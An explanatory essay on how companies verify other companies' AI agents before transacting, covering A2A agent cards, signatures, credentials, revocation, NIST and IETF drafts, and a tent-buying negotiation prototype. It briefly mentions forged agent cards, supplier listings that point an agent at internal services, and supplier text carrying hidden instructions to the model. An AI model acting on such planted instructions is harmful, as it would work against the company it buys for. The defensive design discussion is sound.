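# Identity checks for AI agents that transact between companies

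## What a company must know about another company's agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal, with limited supervision. Companies are beginning to let their agents deal with other companies' agents to order goods, pay invoices, or request medical and insurance data. An identity check is whatever a company does, before acting on another agent's request, to establish who is behind that agent and what it is allowed to do. The counterparty is the other agent together with the company behind it.

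Agents need a common language for this, and one candidate is A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that the Linux Foundation hosts. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), more than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, and some already used it in production. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counts 65 organisations that publish an agent card, the file that lists an A2A agent's name, provider, abilities and address. But only ten of them publish a card that a client built to the standard can read.

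Two hypothetical cases show what the checks are for. In the first, an agent that claims to buy for a hotel chain sends a kitchen equipment distributor an order at night for 60 commercial refrigerators. The order is worth £38,000, on thirty days' credit, for delivery to a warehouse the distributor has never shipped to. In the second, an agent that claims to work for a clinic asks a pharmacy at night for the full list of medicines it has dispensed to a patient who has an appointment at the clinic the next morning. Neither company has dealt with the agent before.

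Both messages could be ordinary. If the order is false, the distributor could lose goods that it can price and perhaps insure, but it has a few days to find out between accepting the order and loading the lorry. The pharmacy has no such interval, and nobody can recall the list once it has been sent.

### Five separate questions

The distributor and the pharmacy need answers to the same five questions, though they will weigh them differently:

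- **Which agent is this?** The recipient has to tell this agent from all others, and to recognise it if it returns next week.
- **Which company does it act for?** Somebody has to pay for the refrigerators, and somebody has to answer for the patient's data.
- **What is its mandate?** A mandate is a recorded grant of authority that sets out what an agent may do, within what limits and until when.
- **For what purpose does it ask?** A clinic that is about to treat the patient has a good reason to see the list. The same clinic compiling a marketing database does not.
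- **Are its credentials still valid?** A credential is a statement about an agent, person or company, which an issuer signs so that others can check it. The issuer can withdraw it before it expires, and the name for that is revocation.

Checking only which company an agent belongs to doesn't establish what the agent is allowed to do, why it is making a request or whether it is still in service, so such a check would let through all of the following cases. The hotel chain's genuine agent might place an order above its £5,000 limit. The clinic's genuine agent, which is entitled to fetch medicine lists for treatment, might request them for the clinic's marketing department. An agent that the hotel chain retired on Friday might still have working keys on Monday.

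The agent and its principal also need separate names. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposes credentials that show both, so that a company can write rules about the pair and later attribute an action to the right party. For example, a rule could let a particular agent read a record when it is acting for a particular clinic. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Submission does not imply endorsement.

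### What a signature, a certificate and a DID can establish

Most of the answers start with a digital signature. The agent holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message. If someone changes £38,000 in the message to £83,000, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message.

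A valid signature does not show who holds the signing key. It also does not show that the message is fresh, since a thief can copy a signed message and send it again. To guard against such copying, the relying party, the company that acts on the result of an identity check, can choose a random number and have the agent sign it. Engineers call this proof of possession. King and colleagues require some form of it in authentication, the step of checking that a sender holds the identity it claims.

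A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a given name, usually a web domain. Certificate authorities, firms that browsers and operating systems trust to make these statements, sign them. Browsers rely on certificates whenever they open an encrypted page over TLS, the web's standard encryption protocol. In mutual TLS, both sides present one. This is very useful to a distributor that already knows the hotel chain's domain, but if the distributor doesn't know it, a certificate proves only that somebody controls a plausible-looking domain.

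A decentralised identifier, or DID, works without a certificate authority. It resolves to a short public document containing the public keys that others use to check its holder's signatures. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) gave every agent in a prototype a DID and kept the documents on a shared ledger, where only the holder of the private key could change them. An agent can then replace its keys without asking anyone and keep the same identifier. This makes DIDs good for recognising an agent seen before. But anybody can create a DID, and the document holds no identity attributes, so a DID alone doesn't show the distributor that an agent is linked to the hotel chain.

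### Credentials, and who has to be believed

Someone other than the agent has to vouch for which company it represents and what its mandate is. They can do this with a verifiable credential, which follows a standard format set by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The issuer signs the credential and gives it to the agent to store. When the agent presents the credential, it signs the whole presentation with its own key, so a thief who copies the credential cannot use it without that key. A relying party can check the credential without contacting the issuer, except to learn whether the issuer has revoked it.

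The distributor might want two credentials before selling the refrigerators. A bank or company register could issue one that ties the hotel chain to its DID. The hotel chain could issue the other, authorizing its agent to buy kitchen equipment, up to £5,000 an order, until 31 December. The pharmacy would have little use for a bank's credential and would look for one from whoever licenses clinics.

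Cryptography confirms which key signed a credential, but not whether the signer was in a position to know what the credential states. The verifier must also recognise the issuer and believe it on that particular claim, which Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues call organisational trust. In their prototype, a newly deployed agent receives a basic credential from its own organisation's deployment software. Agents elsewhere cannot verify this credential, because the organisation makes the necessary keys available only internally. To deal with another organisation, the agent needs a richer credential from an issuer which that organisation recognises.

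These tools are worst at verifying purpose. The clinic's agent can attach a signed statement that the list is for treatment. The signature will make it hard for the clinic to deny later that its agent made the statement, but the statement may still be false. In health care, the stated reason for requesting data is called the purpose of use, and a pharmacy that accepts one is relying on the clinic's honesty and perhaps on its fear of being caught.

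### Why a bearer token does not prove identity

The quick way to connect an agent skips nearly all of this. A developer gives the agent a bearer token, a digital pass that works for anyone who presents it, including a thief. A static API key, a fixed password for a software service, has the same flaw. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write in the NIST post *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) that both "do not prove identity". Copies sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. An API key also tends to give access to a whole service, with no way to limit the agent to one kind of request.

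If the hotel chain's agent presents a bearer token, the distributor can tell that someone was issued the token, but not whether it was this agent. The remedy is to tie the token to a key, so that whoever presents the token must also sign with the key. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) is an existing standard for this, and Fisher and Galluzzo expect it to defeat many token thefts. Later, on 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

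Password sharing does even more damage. When an employee lends an agent their login, the other company's systems identify the agent as the employee, so the company cannot apply a rule about agents. NIST singles out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas where this does the most harm, because in both a party must not be able to deny afterwards what it did.

### The exchange, step by step

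Suppose the hotel chain's buying agent contacts the distributor's selling agent over A2A. The current version of A2A is 1.0. According to MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026), connector software released on 2 November targets that version.

The buying agent must first find the address of the distributor's agent. It can look for an agent card at a fixed location on the distributor's web domain, consult a catalogue, or use an address someone entered beforehand. A2A has no standard agent registry. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a builder's guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, notes that companies with many agents must build or buy their own index. King and colleagues recommend that an agent treat anything it discovers as untrusted until authentication succeeds.

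The buying agent then fetches the card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data format, marks these parts of a card as required:

- the agent's name, description and version
- the addresses at which it answers, with the protocol version for each
- its capabilities and skills
- the default types of input and output it handles

The card's provider field, signatures and security schemes, which tell callers how to authenticate, are all optional. A valid card can therefore omit the company behind the agent, and any company name it includes is text that the card's author supplied. The format has no dedicated field for a mandate, a purpose of use or an expiry date. Companies that want to exchange these have to agree on an extension or carry them in a separate credential.

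If the card has a signature, the buying agent should check it. Version 0.3 added a field for signatures, and version 1.0 specified how to check them. Software removes the signature field and puts the remaining fields in a standard order without extra spaces, so that both sides compute over identical text. It then finds the public key that the signature refers to and uses it to verify the signature. Changing one character of the distributor's address makes the check fail, which matters because one known forgery copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

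Ghumare warns about the limits of a valid signature: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity." A signature can include the web location of its own key, so a forger can sign a false card with their own key, point to that key, and produce a signature that passes verification. A valid signature identifies the card's publisher only if the buying agent already has reason to connect the key with the distributor.

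All of this protects the hotel chain. In A2A, the card describes the agent that receives the call, and the calling agent doesn't need one. The distributor, whose £38,000 of stock is at risk, sees only the credentials that the buying agent attaches to its requests, and the two companies must arrange outside A2A how the agent gets them. An agent from a company the distributor has never heard of may have only a login from an outside provider. The permitted methods range from mutual TLS down to a plain API key, and two companies can comply fully with A2A while relying on a bearer token alone for the whole transaction.

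The prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues adds the missing credential check on top of A2A. Two organisations have two agents each, built with different toolkits, and agents from the two sides must authenticate each other before they do anything else. One agent bundles its verifiable credentials, signs the bundle with the key behind its DID, and sends it. The other looks up the DID document and verifies the signature on the bundle. It then looks up the issuer's keys, verifies the signature on the credential inside, and decides whether it trusts that issuer. Then the agents swap roles. The keys were stored on a public test ledger that the Province of British Columbia operates, and neither organisation ran any part of it.

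In that design, ordinary software did the cryptography, but the language model decided which step came next, following instructions in plain English. The researchers gave the model this role because it can weigh claims that aren't in a fixed format and adapt the procedure to the situation. But their own evaluation found limitations when the model alone controlled the security steps, so the choice looks doubtful for a company with stock to lose. A distributor would do better to fix the sequence in code and use the model to negotiate delivery dates.

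The company must next check whether the credential has been revoked, because the hotel chain may have withdrawn it an hour ago even if it passes every test so far. King and colleagues recommend credentials that last hours or days, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a stolen key's credential runs for 24 hours and cannot be revoked, a thief can have most of a day to use it. King and colleagues therefore require a way to revoke even short-lived credentials in an emergency. A relying party that keeps a local copy of revocation status should refresh it every few minutes where the stakes are high, and perhaps hourly where they are lower.

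Sometimes the status service does not respond. The draft advises deciding in advance what to do then: reject the credential in high-assurance settings, or, in lower-risk ones, accept it, log that its status was not checked, and verify it later. The distributor can accept the order provisionally and hold the lorry until the service is back. The pharmacy should refuse or find another way to reach the clinic, because it would already have sent the list by the time it could verify the credential.

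The distributor acts on the order itself only after these steps. Its software finds that the £38,000 order exceeds the mandate's £5,000 limit. The distributor can then refuse the order, or use an A2A feature to pause the task and tell the other side what authorisation is missing. Ghumare stresses that the pause does not itself grant any authorisation, and that an approval given during one pause does not cover later messages about the same task. The approval should also go directly to the agent that needs it, because if it passes through a chain of agents, each of them can read it.

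For an approved action, King and colleagues recommend an access token that expires within minutes or hours, and they bar its reuse for unrelated operations unless policy allows it. One company's systems often can't recognize another's token, so a gateway between them exchanges it for one with narrower rights that the receiving company accepts. Both sides log the time, the agent, its principal, any intermediate agents, and the decision. The intermediate agents matter because the requesting agent may be acting for another agent two companies away, and a receiver that checks only the last agent can end up using its own access on behalf of someone who has none.

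### Assurance levels were made for people

Each check above either passes or fails. Identity specialists also grade how much confidence a pass justifies, and they call this grade an assurance level. The usual reference in the United States is NIST's Special Publication 800-63-4, *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which sets out three scales of three levels each.

Identity assurance describes how thoroughly someone verified at enrolment that an applicant is who they claim to be. The lowest level requires a fairly light check of evidence, and the highest requires the applicant to appear before trained staff, who also collect a biometric. Authentication assurance describes the strength of each later login, from a single factor such as a password up to a cryptographic key that resists phishing and cannot leave its hardware. When one organisation sends another a signed statement that a user has logged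 in, federation assurance describes how well that statement withstands theft or forgery.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) says that NIST intends to apply the relevant parts of these guidelines to agents. A key locked in hardware is good evidence of identity for a program as well as for a person, and the federation scale already covers the kind of signed statement that agents from different companies exchange. Identity proofing is a poor fit for agents because it relies on staff comparing a face with a document, while an agent check must establish the identity of a company and that company's link to a piece of software.

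None of the scales measures authority. The hotel chain's agent could keep its key in the best hardware available, authenticate flawlessly, and still be £33,000 over its limit. This gap does less harm with people, because an employee who logs in usually has a job title, a manager and some sense of what they may sign, while an agent has only what its mandate contains. Grading the mandate would require a separate scale, based on who granted it, how explicitly, and whether it covers the act in question.

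King and colleagues use the term "assurance level", but they have each trust domain (roughly, a company or federation with its own rules) decide for itself which levels to accept. Two companies can therefore both demand "high assurance" and mean different things by it.

### Where the standards stand

NIST's first effort on agent identity concerns agents that an enterprise deploys for its own work, so it covers neither the refrigerators nor the medicine list. The paper by Booth and colleagues is a February 2026 draft concept paper for a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which uses commercial products to build working examples of security standards. The project's three candidate uses are security analysis, software development, and helping staff with everyday tasks. The paper excludes external agents from untrusted sources because a company has more control over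 agents, and a better view of them, inside its own systems. Later rounds could include public-facing agents.

That is a defensible place to begin, but the question "which company does it act for?" hardly arises there. The open questions that NIST put to reviewers in February 2026 are closer to the distributor's problems. They include how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, how to handle authority that one party delegates to another, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

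NIST's comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November, counts more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as planned. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, describes a submission from two coalitions. They argue that when an agent exceeds its authority or somebody compromises its identity, organisations must be able to reconstruct what happened and assign responsibility, which requires records that separate what a human intended from what the agent did.

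In their August post, which draws on responses to the concept paper, Fisher and Galluzzo mainly recommend that every agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the identity of its operator. NIST thinks existing standards already provide the mechanisms for this when agents operate inside an enterprise. Consumer-facing agents are harder because the enterprise has little or no control over their identity and may not be able to tell them from humans. The distributor has the same problem with the hotel chain's agent, which it did not build and cannot inspect.

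The distributor also cannot rely on a clerk to approve every unfamiliar agent, because a clerk who clears two hundred agent requests a day will start to approve them without checking. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this effect with a known attack on login prompts, in which criminals flood a user with requests until the user taps "approve" to make them stop. A second NIST post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

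For dealings between organisations, the most direct list of what is missing comes from the draft by King and colleagues. They describe an enterprise whose agent calls a supplier's agent at a different cloud provider. Both speak the same protocol, and the companies still lack an agreed way to check each other. The draft identifies five recurring gaps:

- A recipient needs to authenticate an agent and tie it to an accountable owner or operator.
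- Because agents often act on delegated authority, a recipient needs a chain of delegation that it can verify, and a way to limit scope and purpose.
- Gateways and other intermediaries need to enforce policy consistently from one organisation to the next.
- Replacing and revoking credentials needs clear rules that both sides understand in the same way.
- Actions and delegations need an audit trail that reveals tampering, above all in regulated industries.

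The draft overlaps heavily with the distributor's and the pharmacy's questions. It puts purpose under delegation, where a principal can restrict what its agent may ask for. This helps a clinic control its own agent more than it helps a pharmacy that suspects the clinic.

The draft is also unfinished. King and colleagues defer the details of several difficult points, including how to represent a chain of delegation, to a later version, and the version of 15 March 2026 expired on 16 September. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, has authors at OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, among others, and carried an expiry date of 3 December. It too builds on existing standards, chiefly the OAuth 2.0 family, which web services already use to grant each other limited access.

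That is probably the right choice for keys and tokens, since the mechanisms exist and engineers know how they fail. But it doesn't settle whose word the distributor should take about a hotel chain it has never dealt with. King and colleagues require the two sides to establish trust first, for instance by configuring in advance which issuers each will accept. Nobody has done this for an unknown agent that places an order at night.

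## A retailer's buying agent negotiates with four suppliers

The MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a prototype in which a buying agent has to judge sellers, whereas the refrigerator distributor had to judge a buyer it did not know. The alliance is an industry association for modular business software. One of its working groups wrote the code for the buyer and the suppliers and released it as open source. The companies are fictional.

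Meridian Crossing, the retailer, needs 100 more three-season tents. Its agent may pay up to $94 a tent and has to keep that limit secret. Four suppliers, each with its own agent, can cover the whole order.

| Supplier | How its agent bargains | Lowest price it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | Concedes steadily under pressure | $86 |
| Cascade | Opens below Summit and drops faster | $89 |
| Alpine | Barely moves | $95 |
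| RidgeLine | Adversarial, with the best prices in the directory | No negotiation takes place |

Alpine cannot make a sale because its lowest price is $1 above Meridian's limit. Summit would win a long negotiation because its lowest price is $3 below Cascade's.

Companies have let software place orders for decades through electronic data interchange (EDI), in which one firm's system sends another a purchase order in a fixed format. People negotiated the terms of those orders beforehand. In the prototype, the agents negotiate price and delivery themselves, so a mistake about the counterparty can lead to a deal before a person catches it.

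### What the prototype runs on

The buying agent searches a directory for anyone who sells the tent and verifies each candidate's credentials. It then negotiates with every supplier that passed, in separate conversations that run at the same time. Once it has their answers it compares them, commits to one supplier and pays. The working group used an existing standard or product for each layer:

| Layer | What the prototype uses |
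|---|---|
| Messages between companies | A2A version 1.0 |
| Finding suppliers | AGNTCY Agent Directory, with listings in a common format called OASF |
| Identity | W3C decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials |
| Negotiation | A2CN version 0.2.0, a draft standard for offers, counteroffers, acceptances and walking away |
| Payment | USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, through Stripe on the Tempo blockchain |

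The negotiation layer is the least mature. A2CN carries a warning against production use, and the working group tested its code only against the draft's published schemas and a saved example. Those tests don't show that agents built separately from the draft by two companies could reach a deal. The A2A layer has a smaller testing gap. The buying agent reads each supplier's agent card to learn how to reach it, but every agent in the prototype uses the same type of connection, so the working group didn't test any others.

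### Three checks before the first message

A directory listing gives the product, the quantity, the lead time and the web address of the supplier's agent. The supplier writes all of this, so a buying agent that calls the address is connecting to a destination chosen by a stranger. An attacker could list the address of a service inside Meridian's own network and have the agent fetch data from it. A signature on the listing wouldn't prevent this, because it identifies who wrote the address without checking where it leads.

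The prototype therefore checks every address against an approved list before calling it. It also treats the supplier's text as suspect, since it may contain a hidden instruction to the language model that will read it.

The agent then makes three credential checks:

1. The supplier's DID must resolve to a real cryptographic key.
2. An issuer that Meridian trusts must have signed the supplier's credentials.
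3. One of those credentials must state that this agent may commit its employer.

Only the last check would catch, for example, a Cascade customer service agent that has a genuine key and a genuine credential from a respected issuer but no authority to sell 100 tents. None of the three checks covers revocation, so a company with real money at stake would have to add a check for it.

Summit, Cascade and Alpine pass. RidgeLine fails and never receives a message, although its prices are the best in the directory. Not contacting RidgeLine also prevents it from learning how Meridian bargains or sending the model more text.

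Someone at Meridian has to choose the approved list and the trusted issuers in advance. As in the work by King and colleagues, the buying agent therefore cannot deal with a supplier that nobody has approved, however good its credentials are.

### The price of refusing RidgeLine

RidgeLine may be fraudulent, or it may be an honest firm whose credential has expired or came from an issuer Meridian doesn't know. If RidgeLine is honest, Meridian loses any savings it would have offered when the buying agent refuses to talk to it.

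Call that saving S, call the loss from a fraudulent RidgeLine L, and let p be the chance of fraud. The average gain from dealing with RidgeLine is then

(1 − p) × S − p × L

which is above zero only when p is below S / (S + L).

Suppose RidgeLine offers the tents at $80 each and wants full payment in advance. The best verified offer in the prototype's standard run was Cascade's, at $91.68. S is therefore 100 × ($91.68 − $80), or $1,168. If RidgeLine keeps the money and ships nothing, L is $8,000. The limit is 1,168 / 9,168, or about 12.7%, so the deal is worth the risk only if Meridian puts the chance of fraud below that.

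S and L add up to $9,168, which is Cascade's price for the order. This happens whenever the buyer pays everything in advance, and the limit then equals the discount. RidgeLine is 12.7% cheaper than Cascade, so Meridian can tolerate a 12.7% chance of fraud. If RidgeLine were only 3% cheaper, the limit would be 3%.

However, a fraudster can easily exploit the shortcut by offering a low price. An offer of $60 would raise the limit to about 35%, even though a price so far below the market should make a buyer more suspicious. The formula holds p fixed, but p probably rises with the discount. Meridian also lacks a good estimate of p, especially for a supplier that has just failed a credential check.

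The loss can also be larger than the payment. If not having the tents to sell costs Meridian another $3,000 in missed sales, the limit falls to 9.6%. Payment terms have a much bigger effect. If RidgeLine agrees to wait for its money until Meridian has inspected the tents, a fraud costs only the $3,000 in missed sales, and the limit rises to 28%.

Another omission is Meridian's option to investigate before deciding. It could ask RidgeLine for a credential from a different issuer, or have a clerk phone the company on a number from a business register. If such a check could always distinguish an honest supplier from a fraud, its value would depend on what Meridian would do without it. At a 5% chance of fraud, Meridian would take the deal, so the check would be worth up to $400 because it removes a 5% chance of losing $8,000. At a 20% chance, Meridian would refuse the deal, so the check would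 be worth up to $934 because it gives an 80% chance of saving $1,168. A phone call would cost less than either amount.

For an agent that acts alone at night, I would still expect most companies to prefer a flat refusal.

Refusing costs Meridian at most $1,168 on this order, and the software does not have to estimate a probability without evidence.

### What the seller has to know about the buyer

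In the credential checks that the MACH Alliance describes, the buyer always checks the suppliers. The suppliers face the same problem as the refrigerator distributor. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes this problem as normal in agent commerce today.

How much a seller needs to know about a buyer depends on whether the buyer pays before the goods ship. Meridian's agent sends the money once the deal closes, so Cascade can wait for it to arrive before shipping and needs to know fairly little about Meridian. The refrigerator distributor sells to the hotel chain on thirty days' credit, so besides checking the agent's principal and mandate, it needs to know that the chain pays its bills and that the delivery address belongs to the chain.

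The break-even formula also works for sellers. S becomes the profit on a genuine order, and L becomes the cost of goods that the seller never gets paid for. The two add up to the price, so the limit equals the profit margin. If the distributor makes a hypothetical 10% on refrigerators, it should ship the £38,000 order on credit only if the order has a less than 10% chance of being false. Sellers with thinner margins therefore need better identity checks.

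A supplier also has a reason to check the buyer before it quotes a price. Summit's floor of $86 is as secret as Meridian's ceiling of $94, and a competitor could learn it by posing as a retailer and bargaining Summit's agent down. This would have worked at one stage of the prototype, when five identical runs all settled at exactly the supplier's floor because the working group had given the suppliers' agents no reason to end a negotiation without a deal.

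### A laptop purchase with checks in both directions

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds its design around a hypothetical scenario in which a user asks an agent to buy a laptop. The agent finds and contacts a merchant's agent, and the two verify each other's identity before the merchant's agent looks up its stock. The user's agent then pays within its authorised limits, and the merchant's agent confirms the order and starts delivery.

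These six steps have to meet five requirements. The agent must establish that its own user is giving the orders, find merchants through a secure directory, take part in mutual authentication, stay within its permissions, and leave records that can settle a dispute. None of the tent prototype's three credential checks covers the first requirement. If an intruder took control of Cascade's selling agent, the agent's credentials would still be genuine, so Meridian's agent would accept them.

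Lin and colleagues see a related weakness in private keys. A thief who has an agent's key can run any program and sign the results, and the counterparty will see a valid signature. Their remedy is to run the agent's program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof of which program ran without revealing its private inputs. The agent's identifier includes a fingerprint of the program, so a thief's substitute program cannot produce a matching proof.

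The agent must also present a mandate that its user has signed, which the other side checks for scope, expiry and revocation.

In a prototype on an Apple M1 computer, each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to generate and 14 to 93 milliseconds to verify. Generating the proofs for a full sequence, with a check of the user's face, a check of the agent's configuration and three rounds of work, took about two minutes and 40 seconds. That is tolerable for one laptop but would be a nuisance in a negotiation, since each round would add nearly 40 seconds.

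The face check suits a shopper better than a retailer whose agent reorders stock while its staff are asleep. The proof establishes only that the agent ran the program it committed to, so it will still be valid if a merchant's text misleads the language model into a bad decision.

### Checking again just before the purchase

*AGTP Merchant Identity and Agentic Commerce Binding* (Hood, 2026) puts the decisive check at the end of the process. It is another individual Internet-Draft, and this version, from May, was due to expire on 27 November 2026. AGTP, the Agent Transfer Protocol, is a proposed protocol for requests between agents. The draft addresses an imbalance in AGTP purchases: the request identifies the buying agent, its principal and its budget, but the merchant is known only by its address.

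Under the draft, a buying agent must fetch the merchant's identity document immediately before it buys. It then checks the following:

- The document declares that its holder is a merchant.
- The signature of the registry that vouches for the document is valid.
- The merchant's status is active, which rules out one that the registry has suspended or revoked.
- The merchant's trust tier is high enough for the amount of this purchase.

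For the top tier, the registry must technically verify the merchant's identity and see evidence that the legal entity exists. A middle-tier merchant states its own identity without outside verification, and its document must carry a warning. The bottom tier is for testing. It makes sense to require a higher tier for larger orders, because the loss from fraud grows with the size of the order.

If any check fails, the agent must not send the order or silently continue without verification. Programmers like to let the agent continue anyway, because a completed sale looks better in a demonstration than one that stops.

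When the checks succeed, the agent sends a fingerprint of the identity document with its order. The merchant's server compares the fingerprint with its own current document and returns status code 458, "Counterparty Unverified", if the two differ. Hood expects this comparison to catch an order diverted to another server, which it will do if that server is honest. A criminal's server could skip the comparison and accept the order. The buyer would therefore also have to verify the signature on the reply, but by then it would already have sent the order and its payment details.

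Meridian's agent checks suppliers before it says anything to them, and Hood's checks them before it commits. A company needs both checks, because the first will miss a registration that lapses during the negotiation, and the second comes after the agent has told an unverified supplier what it wants and how it bargains. The later check also depends on fresh data, and the April version of Hood's draft gave registries 60 seconds to pass on a change in a merchant's status. That version also had a separate identity document for merchants and used a different status code, 455, so anyone who builds on the draft should expect it to change again.

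The draft also helps sellers with a signed statement called an Intent-Assertion. It names the principal, the agent and the merchant, identifies the goods, and sets a maximum amount. The merchant can accept it only once, and Hood recommends that it expire after five minutes. Such a statement could show the refrigerator distributor that the hotel chain had authorised this agent to place this order. It would not show whether the chain pays its bills.

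A seller wants proof that the buyer's mandate covers the price, but a seller that sees "up to $94 a tent" in the mandate learns how much it can charge. In Hood's example, the buyer sends a budget limit of $850 with an order for $842.17, which does little harm because the merchant has already quoted its price. If Meridian's agent sent its limit with an opening offer, the suppliers would have much less reason to go lower. The agent should prove its authority only after the two sides agree on a price, and only for that amount. Lin and colleagues describe a way for the holder of a credential to prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing the underlying data. A buyer could in principle use the same technique to prove that its limit covers the price without revealing the limit.

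### When the supplier is genuine and the deal is bad

A procurement manager might object that identity checks address the wrong danger, since most suppliers are who they claim to be and a company can still lose money to them. The MACH Alliance points out that even when every signature is valid and every term falls within policy, the company may discover only at its quarterly review that it overpaid. The prototype produced several examples of this.

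One came from timing. Meridian's agent negotiates with three verified suppliers at once, and without a rule about when to accept, the first supplier to offer an acceptable price wins the order. The working group's remedy is to wait for every supplier's final answer before accepting any offer. In the standard run, this let the agent compare Cascade's $91.68 with Summit's $92.24 and choose Cascade. The difference is only $56 on the whole order, but a company that buys every day without this rule would keep losing such sums and receive no alert.

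Weak bargaining cost the retailer more. In early runs no competitive supplier took part, so the agent had no rival price to point to and settled at an average of $91.88. It paid the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 38%. The working group responded by letting the agent keep a list of the quotes it has received and use a rival's price to press for a better one while rounds remain. Turning RidgeLine away also weakens the agent's bargaining position, since every supplier that fails the identity checks is one fewer rival to bargain with.

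The agent could also offer more than the supplier was asking, so each counteroffer now has to stay below both Meridian's ceiling and the supplier's latest price. Because a language model explains its offers in ordinary sentences, the agent could also reveal its ceiling in conversation. An automated test now blocks any new version of the software that lets a private figure into an outgoing message or a prompt. The test compares numerical values because the model once wrote a figure as "9.168k" and once in full-width digits, the wide numerals used in East Asian typesetting.

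In the prototype, a person must approve any payment above $9,100. The standard run totals $9,168, so it always stops for approval. When language models negotiated, between 53% and 64% of runs stopped, and in the rest the agent paid without human approval.

A threshold on the amount is a crude test of a good deal, though. For 100 tents it works out at $91 each, so a settlement at $90.90 needs no approval, even though Summit would have gone as low as $86. The approval also comes after the agent has accepted the offer, so a person who says no is withholding payment on a deal, which may have legal consequences. But offers outside the mandate wait for a person's decision before the agent accepts them, and a kill switch can stop every live negotiation.

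Each side keeps its own signed record of the conversation in case they later disagree about the terms. The entries are chained together so that later edits can be detected. The offer in one record should match the acceptance in the other. The agent also keeps records of failed negotiations, because an auditor is likely to ask about those.

Tests at the software company Salesforce point to the same weakness in bargaining. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) had buyer and seller agents negotiate ten terms of a vehicle purchase, including price, warranty and delivery date. Agents with information about the other side's priorities identified what it cared about more than 70% of the time, but they didn't use this to make better trades. When sellers knew the buyer's priorities, they got worse results, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. In separate tests, product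 photos and similar images made sales pitches about 17% more persuasive to buying agents than text alone. Identity checks don't prevent this, because verified sellers can use such images too.

The prices in the tent prototype are a poor guide to real markets, because the working group wrote both sides of the negotiation and the outcomes depended on its settings. After the five runs that all ended at the supplier's floor price, the group gave each supplier private circumstances that provided a reason to refuse, such as another buyer in waiting or an approaching quarter end. The failures are more informative than the prices. Most of them showed up only over many runs, and the MACH Alliance cautions that watching a demo does not count as evidence.

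So the manager is right that identity checks don't produce good deals, but fraud puts far more money at risk than a bad price does. Meridian's mandate limits how much it can overpay a genuine supplier. If it pays $94 instead of Summit's $86, it overpays by $800. If it paid a fraudulent RidgeLine in advance, it would lose $8,000.

### What companies already run

Live procurement between two companies' software exists in a restricted form. Keelvar sells a platform on which large companies invite suppliers to bid for orders. Holland (2026), in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, reports that the platform hosted its first events with automated bidders on the supplier side in December 2025. There were 74 that month and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of the platform's sourcing events in July. Holland is Keelvar's founder and chief executive, so the paper's enthusiasm needs some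 discounting, but Holland also warns that monthly figures are uneven and prefers the three-month average of almost 670.

These negotiations are simpler than the one over the tents. A supplier programs its pricing rules into software once, and the software then prices each request and revises the bid when the buyer's agent sends feedback. The method is spreading fastest in freight, parcels, packaging and maintenance supplies, where prices come from a rate card or a formula. Some suppliers' software may contain no AI model, and in those negotiations only the buyer has an agent in the strict sense.

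Identity is simpler too, because both sides work inside one platform and the buyer's side selects and invites the suppliers. Holland's list of essential controls includes spending thresholds, audit trails and a pause when an event departs from the expected pattern. It doesn't include a procedure for verifying unknown counterparties, but there is little need for one when suppliers join by invitation.

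Walmart's system is also live, but its agent negotiates with people at the suppliers. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* explains that the retailer has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Hiring enough buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it gained, so Walmart used a text chatbot from the software company Pactum. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) describes a three-month pilot and cites a November 2022 result that the chatbot was closing agreements with 68% of the suppliers it approached.

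*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Walmart now lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, whereas at the shipping company Maersk a person approves the final agreement. Pactum's own account, Herle's *Understanding Agentic AI in Procurement*, says that negotiations that once took weeks now finish in minutes. None of this tests identity checks between agents, because Walmart approaches companies that already supply it and a person responds for the supplier.

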